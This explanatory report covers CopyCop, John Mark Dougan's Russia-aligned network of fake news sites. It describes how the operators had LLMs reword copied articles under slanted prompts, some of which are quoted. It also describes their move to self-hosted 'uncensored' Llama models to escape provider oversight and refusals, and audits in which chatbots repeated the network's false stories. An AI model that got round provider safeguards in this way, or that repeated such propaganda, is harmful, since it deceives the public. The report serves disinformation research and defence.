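# CopyCop: John Mark Dougan's network of AI-rewritten fake news sites

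## Who ran the network and who paid for it

CopyCop is a Russia-aligned network of fake news websites that copy real articles from other outlets and reword them, often with a political slant. The sites do this with large language models (LLMs), AI systems that can write and rewrite text on instruction. They pose as local newspapers and independent news outlets in the United States and Europe, and have also published invented stories about Western and Ukrainian politicians. Recorded Future, an American company that sells intelligence about online threats, named the network. John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who has lived in Russia since 2016, ran at least part of it.

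From 2023, researchers and reporters worked out Dougan's role from server addresses, conversations with him and documents that an intelligence service had obtained. In November 2026, hackers published messages and files from Dougan's computers. The leaked material confirms that a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise (CGE), paid for his work. It is weaker evidence about the role of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, in directing that work.

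### From Palm Beach to Moscow

Dougan served in the US Marines and then, from 2005 to 2008, as a Palm Beach County sheriff's deputy. He later set up PBSOTalks, a website where anyone could anonymously post grievances and sensitive information about local officials. According to *The Fugitive Florida Deputy Sheriff Who Became a Kremlin Disinformation Impresario* (Sadeghi, 2024), the officials accused him of publishing the home addresses of 14,000 police officers, judges and others on the site. McKenzie Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. Dougan told her that he had hacked nothing and had only exploited a flaw in the county's database.

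He was already using false identities in Florida. He emailed voters in the name of a county commissioner, urging them to vote against the sheriff. He posed as a New York heiress to get damaging admissions from one of the sheriff's advisers, and he leaked confidential material as "BadVolf", supposedly a Russian technology worker. Dougan confirmed all of this in writing to The New York Times, which published *Once a Sheriff's Deputy in Florida, Now a Source of Disinformation* by Steven Lee Myers in May 2024. He told Sadeghi that he used the BadVolf identity so that federal agents would blame a fictional person for recordings he had released.

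FBI agents linked BadVolf to Dougan and searched his home in March 2016. He fled that year to Russia, which he had first visited in 2013, and received asylum there. Palm Beach prosecutors later charged him with extortion and wiretapping. Sadeghi dates the charges to 2018, while Alvarova, in *Traitor for Hire*, an opinionated newsletter essay from November 2026, says there were 21 charges, filed in 2017.

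In Moscow, Dougan became a regular on state television and ran a YouTube channel from a well-equipped studio. His films looked like the work of an independent American reporter. In early 2023, NewsGuard compared them with films by the state broadcaster RT and found them identical. According to NewsGuard's co-founder Steven Brill, whose account Sadeghi reprints, RT had paid for the productions and let Dougan and a British associate, Mike Jones, post them under their own names, which evaded YouTube's ban on RT. The Russian state was therefore funding some of Dougan's work before anyone had connected him with a fake newspaper.

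### Two names, one operation or two

Microsoft uses the name Storm-1516 for a Russian campaign of staged videos and invented stories, many of which appeared on Dougan's sites. Some writers treat CopyCop and Storm-1516 as synonyms, while others see the websites as one of several outlets for a larger campaign.

Sources also disagree about Dougan's rank in Storm-1516. He "is considered the architect" of the operation, according to Hock's *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (2026), published by the German investigative newsroom CORRECTIV. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s biggest disinformation machine isn’t RT—it’s run by a Florida ex-cop* (2025) describes him as directing it only "in part", despite its headline.

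The narrower description fits the leaked files better. A longer German account of the files, *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* ("Your fight is on the information front"; Bernhard, 2026), holds the think tank responsible for Storm-1516. It places Dougan on a team that the think tank's director, Valery Korovin, gathers every few weeks in an office on Bryusov Lane in Moscow. Dougan had bosses and quarrelled with them. He built the software for mass-producing articles, which Bernhard calls the heart of the campaign, but that doesn't mean he was behind everything the campaign did.

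Another reason to keep the names apart is that a receipt for web hosting is good evidence of who kept a website online, but much poorer evidence of who hired an actor for a staged video the site later embedded.

### What outsiders established before the leak

The first solid link to Dougan came from DC Weekly, a site that presented itself as a Washington political newspaper but operated from Moscow. Sadeghi came across it in late November 2023. It had falsely reported that the United States had bought Ukraine's president a mansion in Florida, and it also ran a widely shared false story about yachts. One of its star reporters, "Jessica Devlin", did not exist. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, of Clemson University in South Carolina, investigated the site and its stories. In *Infektion's Evolution*, published that December, they reported that DC Weekly sat on an IP address, the number that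 identifies a machine on the internet, belonging to Dougan.

This tied Dougan to the machine but did not show who wrote the articles or who paid the bills. An innocent explanation was possible in principle, because Dougan had worked in Moscow as an IT consultant, and consultants host other people's websites. When Sadeghi asked him, he denied any affiliation with DC Weekly. He then exchanged messages with her for months, hinting at what he knew but admitting nothing.

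The innocent explanation became much harder to believe on 29 May 2024, when NewsGuard and The New York Times both published long articles about Dougan. By then, Sadeghi had found 167 websites that appeared to belong to the same network, most of them posing as local news. She also counted 15 films on his YouTube channel, which the platform had since removed. NewsGuard estimated that false stories from all these outlets had drawn more than 37 million views. The Times reported that Dougan had confirmed the Florida impersonations. This is better evidence of his character than of his control over the network, but it suggests that the invented reporters on his sites continued an old habit.

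NewsGuard had an interest in the story. In February 2023 someone claiming to be from the FBI called Brill at home, and four days later Brill received a threatening message in the same voice. The following month Dougan posted a video that attacked Brill, played part of the first call and showed Brill's house from the air. Dougan denies that the aerial picture came from a hired drone. FBI agents told Brill that they had traced both calls to Dougan in Moscow. Brill then wrote about the affair in a book, and NewsGuard's *Special Report* (2024) promoted the findings about the websites together with an excerpt from the book, days before it went on sale.

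NewsGuard and Recorded Future also gain commercially when the threat of disinformation looks large. The web page for NewsGuard's *The Who and How of Ten Years of Russian Disinformation* lists the company's products, including reliability ratings, risk briefings and safety services for AI developers. Recorded Future sells its customers warnings about operations like this one. Both companies' estimates of reach therefore deserve more caution than their technical findings, which other people can check. The university researchers, who had no quarrel with Dougan, had reached the same conclusion on the central question of who was behind DC Weekly.

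In October 2024, Catherine Belton of The Washington Post reported that Dougan was working directly with the GRU on material against Kamala Harris's presidential campaign and that a GRU officer had provided him with funding. Her story, *American creating deepfakes targeting Harris works with Russian intel, documents show* (2024), drew on Russian documents that a European intelligence service had obtained. The Bangor Daily News (2024) reported that there were more than 150 documents. The Sun Journal, a newspaper in Maine, where Dougan had once been a policeman, carried the same account, along with his long-standing claim to work independently of the Russian government.

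This revealed much more than an IP address because it identified a sponsor. But an intelligence service had obtained the papers, and outsiders could not examine the full collection themselves.

Dougan's private reaction suggests that he did not think the Post article was made up, since he blamed it on a leak. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026), by Dada Lyndell of The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet in exile, quotes a message about the article from the hacked archive: "God damn, but I love that photo. Lol." Dougan sent the article to all his friends and even to people he barely knew. He also became convinced that Mike Jones had passed the information to the American press, and was angry enough to consider suing him.

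### The files from Dougan's computers

On 10 November 2026 hackers put the contents of Dougan's devices online. They are a pro-Ukrainian group that calls itself BORSCHT, according to Raw Story's *'Now we have the receipts'* (2026), which summarises a column by Justin Ling of the Toronto Star. CORRECTIV and The Insider had seen the material before publication. An anonymous person gave CORRECTIV access to it as a reconstructed desktop containing emails, documents, photographs, browser data, chats from several messaging services and a working simulation of Dougan's article-writing program.

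The hackers favour one side in a war and could plausibly have added or left out material. CORRECTIV tested samples of the data and compared them with other information where it could. One person whose email appears in the archive confirmed having sent it to Dougan. Ling also found his own correspondence with Dougan in the files, hundreds of messages going back more than three years.

These checks make a wholesale forgery very unlikely, but they do not authenticate every message. The source also told CORRECTIV that the data are incomplete, so a particular agency may have given orders even if the files contain none.

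Bernhard reports that Dougan's work for CGE dates back to 2021, when the think tank was planning a new foundation and wanted him to look after its website and video streams. The ultranationalist ideologue Alexander Dugin had co-founded CGE, and Korovin is one of Dugin's close associates. Dougan's main contact for payments was Yuri Khoroshevsky, who also appears under the name Khoroshenky. Hock writes that in 2022 and 2023 Khoroshevsky regularly sent Dougan proof-of-payment documents for running the fake websites.

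If Khoroshevsky was forwarding receipts, somebody on the sponsors' side was probably paying the bills, and Dougan needed to know that the sites would stay up. This may explain why accounts of Dougan's income seem to conflict. Ling describes him as being paid by the think tank, while Lyndell concludes that he received virtually no money for his efforts. Both can be roughly right if most of the money went on infrastructure. However, a payment from 2023 does not establish who financed a site that went up in 2025.

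Khoroshevsky also gave Dougan instructions. On 19 May 2022 he wrote to ask Dougan to post two links on his Telegram channel, to stories promoting the conspiracy theory about American biological laboratories in Ukraine and Georgia. Dougan did so at once. According to Lyndell, Unit 29155 had been promoting the same theory since 2018.

Unit 29155 is the part of the GRU known for sabotage and political influence operations, and the whole case for GRU control depends on Khoroshevsky's membership in it. Lyndell states as fact that he was an officer of the unit who worked under cover as CGE's deputy director. Hock more cautiously attributes his membership to earlier media reports. The Czech magazine Voxpot, in *Peníze z Pekingu, správce z Moskvy* ("Money from Beijing, an administrator from Moscow"), attributes it to European intelligence services and points to the Post's 2024 article. The receipts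 are new evidence about the money, but CORRECTIV and Voxpot relied on an already public identification of Khoroshevsky as a member of the unit.

The conclusion is probably still correct. American and European authorities also trace CGE to the GRU, and the European Union has sanctioned Dougan. According to Ling, the hacked messages also show regular contact with the Russian military and with a handler at the FSB, Russia's main security service. Any other explanation would have to account for why a think tank's deputy director was passing on payment records for fake American newspapers. Those records don't show how closely the GRU supervised the daily work.

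Dougan disowned DC Weekly in 2023, and for years he denied any tie to the Russian government. The receipts and his attendance at Korovin's meetings contradict the idea that he was a volunteer working alone.

Dougan's boasts deserve as much skepticism as his denials. He has claimed to be Guccifer 2.0, the online persona that released stolen Democratic Party emails in 2016, but nobody has substantiated this. He may well also exaggerate his importance in private chats, particularly to officials he hopes will pay him. The payment documents, which came from someone else, are therefore better evidence than anything Dougan wrote about himself.

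### A falling-out, and work for Chinese interests

By 2026 the relationship had soured. According to Bernhard, the chats show that Dougan had fallen out with his superiors and was disappointed with his adopted country. Lyndell describes him as short of money and no longer much in demand on television, threatening to move to Belarus and offering his services to security officials who had tired of him. In March 2026, after Russia's communications regulator began blocking Telegram and tightened its restrictions on VPNs (services that get around such blocks), Dougan told friends he was almost ready to call on citizens to rise up against the censorship. Korovin tried to calm him down, writing that there was no point in moving to Russia only to end up in prison, since he could have done that in America.

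By then Dougan had found other work. Voxpot reports that since February 2026 he had been running the Czech site GNEWS.cz and four related sites for Denisa Petriláková, a Czech China specialist. He moved them to new servers, built an app and set up automatic translation into eight languages. The money apparently came from China. GNEWS.cz translates articles from the state-owned China Media Group into Czech, and the leaked messages describe payments of thousands of dollars from the Chinese embassy in Prague for advertising banners.

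NewsGuard and the press-freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders published accounts of Dougan's Chinese work in November 2026. NewsGuard described him in its headline as turning from Russia to China, which may be too strong. Voxpot found evidence that he was a technician maintaining sites that Chinese institutions helped to fund, but this does not show that Beijing recruited him. He also had not broken with Moscow. He told people that he had had enough of Russia, but he kept living there, and in June 2026, four months into the new job, he recorded himself singing "Happy Birthday" to his FSB handler.

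## How AI was used to fill the sites

Most of CopyCop's output consisted of rewritten articles that served as cover, surrounding invented stories with ordinary news so that each site looked like a working newsroom. DC Weekly already worked this way. According to *Generative propaganda* (2025), a study by Wack and colleagues at Clemson, the site used a professional template and took most of its content from other outlets, often using AI to reword it before publication.

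Many of the later sites carried little except filler. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) covers 35 American-themed sites registered that January. By September, only six had carried the network's own stories or appeared on social media. The other 29 were still republishing other people's news, with sections for entertainment and lifestyle. Recorded Future thinks the operators kept such sites in reserve until they had a story to place.

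### One article, from source to fake newspaper

On 16 May 2024 The Epoch Times, an American newspaper that promotes Donald Trump, published an article about Senator John Cornyn's warning of a terrorist threat at the southern border. By the next day two fake sites, Flyover Beacon and Harrisburg Chronicle, had published versions with different headlines and wording but the same picture. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) traces the copying, and the company's other findings explain most of how it was done.

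The operators registered 120 new web addresses that May, nearly all of them between the 10th and the 12th, so the two sites were probably less than a week old when they ran the Cornyn story. Some names, such as Harrisburg Chronicle, suggested a local paper, and a few imitated American newspapers that had closed. Others, such as Policy Paddock and Republic Ripple, were alliterative.

Software then probably collected the article automatically. The network chose its sources to suit each audience. The American sites drew mainly on conservative outlets such as Breitbart and the New York Post, while the British and French ones copied Sky News, the Daily Mail and Le Figaro. The network also used material from Russian outlets, including the state news agency TASS. It usually copied the picture along with the text. In the Cornyn case, the picture's filename still contained The Epoch Times' headline,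 which is how Recorded Future found the original.

An LLM reworded the text, following an instruction about the slant, and translated it where necessary. Producing a different version for each site helped the operators because papers that cover the same event in different words look independent.

The sites also credited articles to invented journalists. Recorded Future counted more than 1,000 of them across the 120 sites, each with a profile. DC Weekly had done this on a smaller scale, and Sadeghi found that it described the nonexistent Jessica Devlin as a "distinguished and highly acclaimed journalist". Researchers at the Gnida Project, who track the network, later found that newer sites had probably begun to use the identities of real journalists. Using real identities harms those journalists and prevents readers from detecting a false byline by checking whether the author exists.

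Recorded Future's first report on the network, *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024), found that each site appeared to upload an article automatically every 60 minutes. By March 2024, a dozen sites had published more than 19,000 articles, not counting DC Weekly's.

### Instructions left in the text

On 16 March 2024, a site called the Miami Chronicle ran an article about how NATO's outdated weapons had failed to help Ukraine. It was a translated summary of an article in the Russian newspaper Gazeta, and it ended with a note that the summary "has been done in a conservative tone, as requested by the user". A week earlier, in a rebuttal to The New York Times, Dougan had said that he owned the Miami Chronicle's web address and others like it, but denied that the sites were part of a Russian influence operation.

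Chat models often add remarks like this to whoever gave them the task. A person pasting the text into a website would normally delete them, but an automated program that doesn't check for them publishes everything the model returns.

The note left by mistake in the Miami Chronicle shows that an LLM produced the text and that somebody had asked for the slant. This is unusually good evidence, because AI-detection software gives only a probability that a text is AI-written, and a slanted article might otherwise reflect the bias of its source.

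Recorded Future found the same mistake on a much larger scale at a site called GB Geopolitics, where more than 90 articles contained the operators' full instruction. It asked for a rewrite "taking a conservative stance against the liberal policies of the Macron administration" and favouring working-class French citizens. All of these articles came from two French outlets, the newspaper La Croix and the broadcaster TV5Monde. The operators seem to have attached a standing instruction to each source and used it wherever the articles were published, which would explain why an instruction about French politics appeared on a site with a British name. Recorded Future drew much the same conclusion. The repetition also suggests that a program supplied the instruction each time.

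Another leftover passage was an instruction to write cynically about the US government and NATO, and to portray Republicans, Trump, Robert F. Kennedy Jr and Russia positively and Democrats, President Biden, the war in Ukraine and "big pharma" negatively. The instruction was general enough to use with almost any news story, which saved labour and meant that nobody had to decide what a particular article should argue.

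These slips appear only in articles where something went wrong, so they can't show how much of the network's output AI wrote. Recorded Future therefore also relied on filenames. Images on the Boston Times, another of the fake papers, had Cyrillic filenames that matched Gazeta headlines. The filenames prove copying but not the use of an LLM, which the slips do show.

### From OpenAI's models to self-hosted ones

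In that first report, of 9 May 2024, Recorded Future judged that the network was very likely using models made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It inferred this from traces in the style and wording of the published articles, without confirmation from OpenAI's records.

The 120 new registrations began the day after the report came out. The operators may have already planned some of them, but other changes also look like a reaction. They moved the new sites from Russian servers to American ones. They also stopped using a traffic-counting tool that had helped Recorded Future list their sites, which left them without detailed visitor figures for the new ones. Recorded Future found fewer traces of AI in the articles, although the telltale image names remained and some headlines now carried a meaningless numbered label, "Special Report".

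By 2025 the network had very probably stopped relying on commercial services for its rewriting. Recorded Future concluded that it was instead running versions of Llama 3 on its own computers. The American company Meta had released this model for anyone to download. The versions the network used were "uncensored", meaning that somebody had altered them to seldom refuse a request.

Self-hosting an LLM appeals to propagandists because it avoids a provider's oversight. A company that offers an LLM over the internet can examine customers' requests, refuse some of them and close accounts, but Meta cannot do any of this to a copy of Llama on a server in Moscow. Self-hosting also avoids a fee for each article, which matters to anyone producing thousands of them, though somebody still has to pay for the computers. The Washington Post and the US Treasury have both reported that the GRU funded Dougan's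 computers.

At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained about bias in AI models. He said there were "no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news" and that Russians should train models from their own perspective. He mentioned an uncensored version of Llama and said he had asked TASS for access to its articles. He wanted to use them for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected texts. So he wanted a model that would take the Russian side without being told to.

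Other evidence besides these remarks also suggests that Dougan hosted his own models. In March 2025, a server linked to him displayed a login page for software for chatting with self-hosted models. That same year, he told a French television interviewer that he did not rely on commercial services, and the footage showed part of a program that called a locally run model.

The identification of Llama is fairly solid because Dougan mentioned it himself, but the version is an educated guess. Recorded Future named two candidates, partly because they were the most popular uncensored versions of a small Llama model. It also relied on a published passage in which the model's output gave January 2023 as its knowledge cutoff. The candidate's official cutoff was March 2023, and models' statements about their own cutoffs are often wrong.

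Articles produced with the new setup still contained stray replies from the model. That passage about January 2023 appeared on 19 February 2025 in an article on the site Bayou City News, along with a warning that the model could not visit other websites. Another article included a reply stating that the text provided was unclear and requesting more context. Both passages mention JSON, a structured format that lets a program distinguish, for example, a headline from the body of an article. The operators had evidently set up their software to receive answers in that format, but the model sometimes returned conversational replies instead.

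Recorded Future attributes these failures partly to the uncensoring, because altering a model to stop it refusing can also make it worse at following instructions. That is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the network printed the same kind of leftovers in 2024, when it was probably using OpenAI's much more capable models. In both periods it published whatever the model returned, apparently without anyone reading it first.

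The network used an LLM even on stories it cared about. In June 2025 Silver City News published an "exclusive" about supposedly leaked NATO intelligence that predicted a huge Russian attack on Ukraine. The article ended with the words "Please note that this rewrite aims to provide a clear and concise summary". The distinction between rewritten articles and invented stories is therefore somewhat blurred, because an LLM had worked on the text that readers saw, even if people made up the claim.

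LLMs also made it easier for the network to publish in new languages. In July 2025 it opened a group of sites under the name Truefact, which posed as a fact-checking organisation and published in Swahili, Turkish and Ukrainian, all new languages for the network. The Turkish and Ukrainian sites still had the website template's default name, The World Times. An operator who doesn't know Turkish can use an LLM to fill a Turkish site, but may not be able to judge whether it would convince Turkish readers.

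### The program in the leaked files

Until November 2026, outsiders had to work out how AI was used to fill the sites from the mistakes it left. The 2026 leak gave them a simulation of Dougan's program to examine, and he has confirmed to NewsGuard that the leak is genuine. *Dougan-Leak* (Wannenmacher, 2026), an article for the fact-checking site Mimikama, summarises what NewsGuard and CORRECTIV found in the files.

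The program filled more than 40 sites with thousands of articles. Some sites posed as American local papers, and others published in foreign languages. The program instructed the AI to write from a pro-Russian perspective. This confirms Recorded Future's central inference from the leftover text two years earlier, that the operators chose the slant before giving the model an article. It also makes the purpose clearer, because the "conservative tone" of the Miami Chronicle alone could have been the preference of an American partisan, which is roughly how Dougan presented himself.

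The leak also includes a request to Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, in which Dougan mentioned an output of 43,000 articles a month. No outsider has confirmed the number, and he often boasted, but it isn't absurd. At the rate Recorded Future observed in 2024, one article an hour per site, 60 sites would publish about 43,000 a month. Forty sites would each need to publish one every 40 minutes. If the figure is right, it probably counts each rewording of the same source article separately, so the number of different news stories would be much smaller.

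According to Wannenmacher, NewsGuard found that Dougan used both Claude and Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, for tasks that included drafting content. Claude did not necessarily write the sites' articles. In the example Wannenmacher describes, it suggested wording that was supposed to sound natural to French speakers, for a planned European website that would present itself as a defender of free speech. A small uncensored model is poor at that sort of work, so it would make sense for Dougan to leave the bulk rewriting to his own server and use a better assistant for text that people would read closely. The published accounts do not establish that he divided the work this way.

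Requests like this are also hard for a company to catch, because asking for idiomatic French on a page about free speech is ordinary and need not reveal who will run the site. Alibaba offers some versions of Qwen for download as well as through its own service, so Dougan's use of Qwen does not by itself mean that Alibaba could have seen what he was doing.

The files also include a document in which Dougan requests access to Russian news archives so that he could adapt a language model to reflect Russian views. CORRECTIV could not tell whether he ever sent it. He said at the round table that he had asked TASS, which suggests that he made some such request, but there is no sign in these accounts that he got the archives or finished training a model on them.

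### What AI companies can do about it

AI companies have acted against Russian propaganda on their own services. In October 2026 OpenAI disrupted two covert operations, one Russian and one Iranian, that had used ChatGPT and fake journalists to place propaganda in media outlets around the world. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* that OpenAI rated their severity at 4 and 5 on a scale that goes up to 6. OpenAI had never before reported an influence campaign that it considered high-impact. A month earlier, Euronews' *Russia used Claude AI for espionage, disinformation and drone swarms* (2026) covered Russian misuse of Anthropic's model.

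Both cases show why Dougan would want a model of his own, though neither is evidence of action against his accounts. Closing an account hurts an operation that needs ChatGPT every day, but it would have made little difference to a program that got its text from a downloaded copy of Llama. A company could probably have interfered most effectively with the articles on CopyCop's sites before 2025, when the network still seemed to depend on OpenAI.

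### Measuring the difference AI made

Whether LLMs made the network's propaganda more effective is harder to establish than how the network used them. DC Weekly offered an unusual opportunity to find out because it was already publishing before it adopted an LLM. Wack and colleagues compared the periods before and after the change, looking at how much the site published, how wide a range of topics it covered and, through a survey, how persuasive people found its articles.

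This approach is valuable because it uses articles from a real operation, which include whatever mistakes DC Weekly's operators made. In a laboratory study, researchers write the AI's instructions themselves and may be more careful or skilled than a hurried propagandist.

The comparison covers only one site, and its before-and-after design cannot separate the effect of the LLM from other changes at about the same time. The operators might have received more money or automated their publishing, and either would raise output even if the LLM contributed little. A site may also cover new topics because the news has changed. A survey has a different weakness, because it measures how people respond to an article that researchers show them, not whether they would have come across it on DC Weekly.

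In June 2024 Recorded Future found that, apart from one French site, the AI-written content on the new sites was getting little or no circulation on social media. It expected this content to matter less in the American election than the network's targeted stories. DC Weekly's successes had also come from material other than rewritten articles. The site helped to spread more than a dozen entirely fictional stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption, that Wack and colleagues describe as "carefully crafted".

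## How invented stories reached politicians, the public and chatbots

CopyCop spread its political message through invented stories, published alongside rewritten articles that made its sites look like working newsrooms. The most successful stories accused Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, or his wife, Olena Zelenska, of spending Western aid on luxuries. Each came with a video or document that seemed to prove the claim.

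The stories usually began somewhere other than the fake newspaper, and most people who saw them probably never visited the site at all.

### From a staged video to real readers

Linvill and Warren use three terms from money laundering to describe the usual route. Placement is the first posting of a false claim. Layering moves the claim through other outlets and accounts, which hides its origin and makes it look more credible. Integration happens when trusted sources and large numbers of real people pass the claim on.

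In 1983, the KGB similarly planted a letter in an Indian newspaper it had helped to create. The letter blamed the United States for AIDS, and later Soviet propaganda could cite the newspaper.

Linvill and Warren follow one of the modern stories almost day by day. On 30 September 2023, a YouTube account with no other videos posted one in which a woman said she had been an intern at Cartier in New York. She claimed that Zelenska had spent $1.1 million there and had got her fired. A receipt appeared on screen just long enough for viewers to take a screenshot.

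On 2 October a news site in Burkina Faso reported the claim, and at least four other African sites followed within hours. The video was their only evidence. The Nigerian newspaper The Nation listed its version alongside "sponsored content", which suggests someone had paid for it, but people who arrived from social media would not have seen the label.

The next day an X account called Woke Martin, whose 306 followers were all empty profiles, began posting the Nation story in replies to right-leaning influencers. One of them, Lord Bebo, shared it a day later and got nearly 750,000 views. Another X account got more than a million, and a Russian-language TikTok post got 1.5 million. More than three dozen Russian outlets ran the story on 4 and 5 October. They could all cite a Nigerian newspaper as the source, as could the Russian embassy in London, which posted a link to it.

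By 5 October the established Western press was already fact-checking the claim rather than spreading it. Two days later the Italian site Open reported that the "intern" was a student and salon manager in St Petersburg who had never worked for Cartier. DC Weekly was the only outlet with an apparently American audience that Linvill and Warren found running the story as news. The operators controlled this fake Washington newspaper and could use it to publish stories that real ones would not.

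The order of these steps varied. In December 2021 Dougan posted a film about a supposed American bioweapons laboratory in Ukraine, which attracted little attention at first. Steven Brill, in an account reprinted by Sadeghi, writes that Russian officials cited it months later to justify the invasion. Dougan also passed on other people's material. Lyndell reports that one of the two links Yuri Khoroshevsky asked him to post in May 2022 led to a Telegram channel with fewer than 1,000 subscribers, so Dougan, a better-known American, was introducing it to his own audience.

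Later, the network's sites could also corroborate each other's stories. In April 2024, a fake Chronicle and the Boston Times both ran a false story that the CIA was working with Ukrainians against Trump's campaign, according to a New York Times article carried by West Hawaii Today (2024). By June, Recorded Future had found at least eight copies of the Boston Times under names such as Michigan Tribune and Patriot Beacon. It also found that known Russian influence networks, including a group of Telegram channels called Info Defense, were promoting CopyCop's invented stories.

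Hock reports that the campaign relies on a network of influencers, who sometimes bring it a large audience. The operators may pay some of them. But the Cartier story suggests that the operators could also get sympathetic influencers to share a story by repeatedly showing it to them. Lord Bebo may not have known where the Cartier story came from.

### The yachts

In late November 2023, while Congress was arguing over a large new aid package for Ukraine, an obscure YouTube channel posted a video claiming that Zelensky had used American aid money to buy two luxury yachts through associates for $75 million. DC Weekly then published an article with pictures of the yachts and documents that supposedly confirmed the sale. The BBC checked with the brokers and found that both yachts were still for sale.

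By then the story had reached Congress. According to an article on the news platform Nordot, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene and Senators J.D. Vance and Thom Tillis "parroted" it. That word fits Greene best, since she promoted the claim on X. Vance asked in an interview whether Americans should accept cuts to Social Security so one of Zelensky's ministers could buy a bigger yacht. He cited no source and may have heard the idea thirdhand.

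Tillis, who supported the aid, described the rumour without endorsing it. After senators met Zelensky in December, he told reporters that some people had objected to the aid, saying the money would be spent on yachts, and that Zelensky had corrected them.

Tillis's remark is still the best evidence of the three that the story mattered. A politician who posts a link may only be pleasing supporters, but Tillis was explaining why corruption had come up among lawmakers who were about to decide on the aid. His remark doesn't show that the yacht story changed anyone's vote. Many Republicans already opposed the package, and the story gave them a vivid example of something they believed anyway.

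### The Bugatti

On 1 July 2024 a French-language site called Vérité Cachée ("Hidden Truth") published a story claiming that Zelenska had bought a Bugatti Tourbillon sports car for €4.5 million. She had supposedly ordered it in June, when she and her husband were in France for the 80th anniversary of the D-Day landings. The evidence was an invoice and a video of a man who said he worked for the Paris dealership.

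Links to the story spread on X within hours. The BBC, which connected the site to Dougan's network, found that a post by the pro-Russian American activist Jackson Hinkle had more than 6.5 million views, and that posts by several other users had at least 12 million in total. The dealership denied making the sale, pointed out that the invoice gave the wrong price and lacked details that a real one would include, and filed a criminal complaint.

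The man in the video was probably at least partly AI-generated, since his mouth moved oddly and the picture had abrupt cuts. Recorded Future had noticed the same technique a few weeks earlier in YouTube videos on two of the network's new sites, which attacked Zelenska, the French government and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. AI-generated witnesses help the operators because there is no actor to track down. Open had exposed the Cartier story by finding the woman who played the intern.

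### Many views, unknown belief

The Bugatti story went viral only weeks after Recorded Future found that hardly anyone was sharing the network's new AI-written articles. This one invented story attracted more attention than thousands of rewritten articles had. People had little reason to share a reworded New York Post article from an unknown site when they could share the original.

NewsGuard's view counts also mostly reflect the invented stories. The 37 million views it had counted by May 2024 included 1.3 million for a claim that Zelensky had bought an estate from King Charles. By October, it had counted 64 million views since September 2023 for material from Dougan and some of the Russians who worked with him, the Sun Journal reported. The increase came partly from more popular stories, such as a video smearing an American candidate that Microsoft said had received nearly 5 million views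 on X in less than a day.

The pace continued after the American election. NewsGuard attributed 24 false claims to Storm-1516 in 2025, compared with 15 to the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik combined, according to Euromaidan Press. In November 2025, five Storm-1516 claims spread through 11,900 articles and posts.

None of these numbers measures how many people believed the stories. A view on social media generally means that a post appeared on somebody's screen, perhaps for a second. Views also come from automated accounts and from people who are laughing at the claim or checking it. One person can account for several views, so a total of 64 million across many stories doesn't show how many different people saw them.

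Linvill and Warren found that the Cartier story spread mainly in communities already inclined to believe it, while many other users questioned it. If most viewers already thought Ukraine's leaders were corrupt, the story could have changed few minds. It may still have strengthened their opinions or given them something to repeat to friends, but measuring these effects would require surveying people who saw it and comparable people who didn't.

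### The 2024 chatbot audit

The stories could also reach the public through chatbots. Someone who would never follow Lord Bebo might ask a chatbot about a rumour, and the chatbot might repeat the claim in a neutral tone, without the odd web address or partisan account that could have warned the reader.

In June 2024 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots with 19 false stories linked to Dougan's sites, all of which it had already debunked. The Independent's *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns* lists ChatGPT, Grok, Copilot and Gemini among the ten. NewsGuard gave each chatbot three prompts per story: a neutral question, a prompt that treated the story as true, and a prompt from a user openly trying to produce disinformation. This made 57 prompts per chatbot and 570 in total.

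The chatbots debunked the story in 245 answers and refused to respond in 144, according to the part of NewsGuard's report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. They repeated it in the other 181 (32%), 152 times as fact and 29 times with a warning. Some treated the Boston Times and the Flagstaff Post, both fake, as real local newspapers. NewsGuard did not publish scores for individual chatbots because it found the problem throughout the industry.

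The 32% figure is a poor estimate of how often chatbots would have misled an ordinary person with an honest question, because two of the three prompts pushed the chatbot towards the falsehood. Someone who asks for a propaganda article and gets one has not been deceived. The rate for neutral questions was probably lower. But people who have just seen a shocking video do ask leading questions, such as why Zelenska bought the car.

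Counting refusals lowers the share of answers that repeated the falsehood. A chatbot that declines to answer doesn't mislead anyone, but it doesn't correct the story either. Excluding refusals, the chatbots repeated the falsehood in about 42% of their answers.

This became important when companies gave their chatbots live web search. In NewsGuard's broader audits of false claims in the news, refusals fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, The Decoder reports. Debunking improved, but false answers also rose, from 18% to 35%. Results varied by product, and the rate for the French company Mistral was 37% in both years, according to Euronews (2025). Some chatbots also cited Russian disinformation campaigns as sources.

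### The 2026 retest

By the summer of 2026, chatbots were handling false stories considerably better. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment that NPR, the American broadcaster, ran with NewsGuard in mid-July. It used 15 false stories that had first appeared since December 2025 and were spread by Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them. NewsGuard asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access, two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true.

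On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking only if it corrected the claim at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. When researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, which earlier audits had not done. It counted only complete failures to challenge the falsehood, and by that measure the chatbots failed less often than the first page of search results. The AI summaries that search engines place above their results did worse than either. Google's summaries debunked the stories most of the time, but Microsoft Bing's usually did not.

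The 32% and roughly 25% figures from the two tests are not directly comparable. The 2024 audit used only stories from Dougan's network and included requests for propaganda, while the later one covered three countries, left such requests out and counted muddled answers as failures. It is still fairly clear that the chatbots improved, since in 2024 they debunked the false claims in response to only 43% of NewsGuard's prompts.

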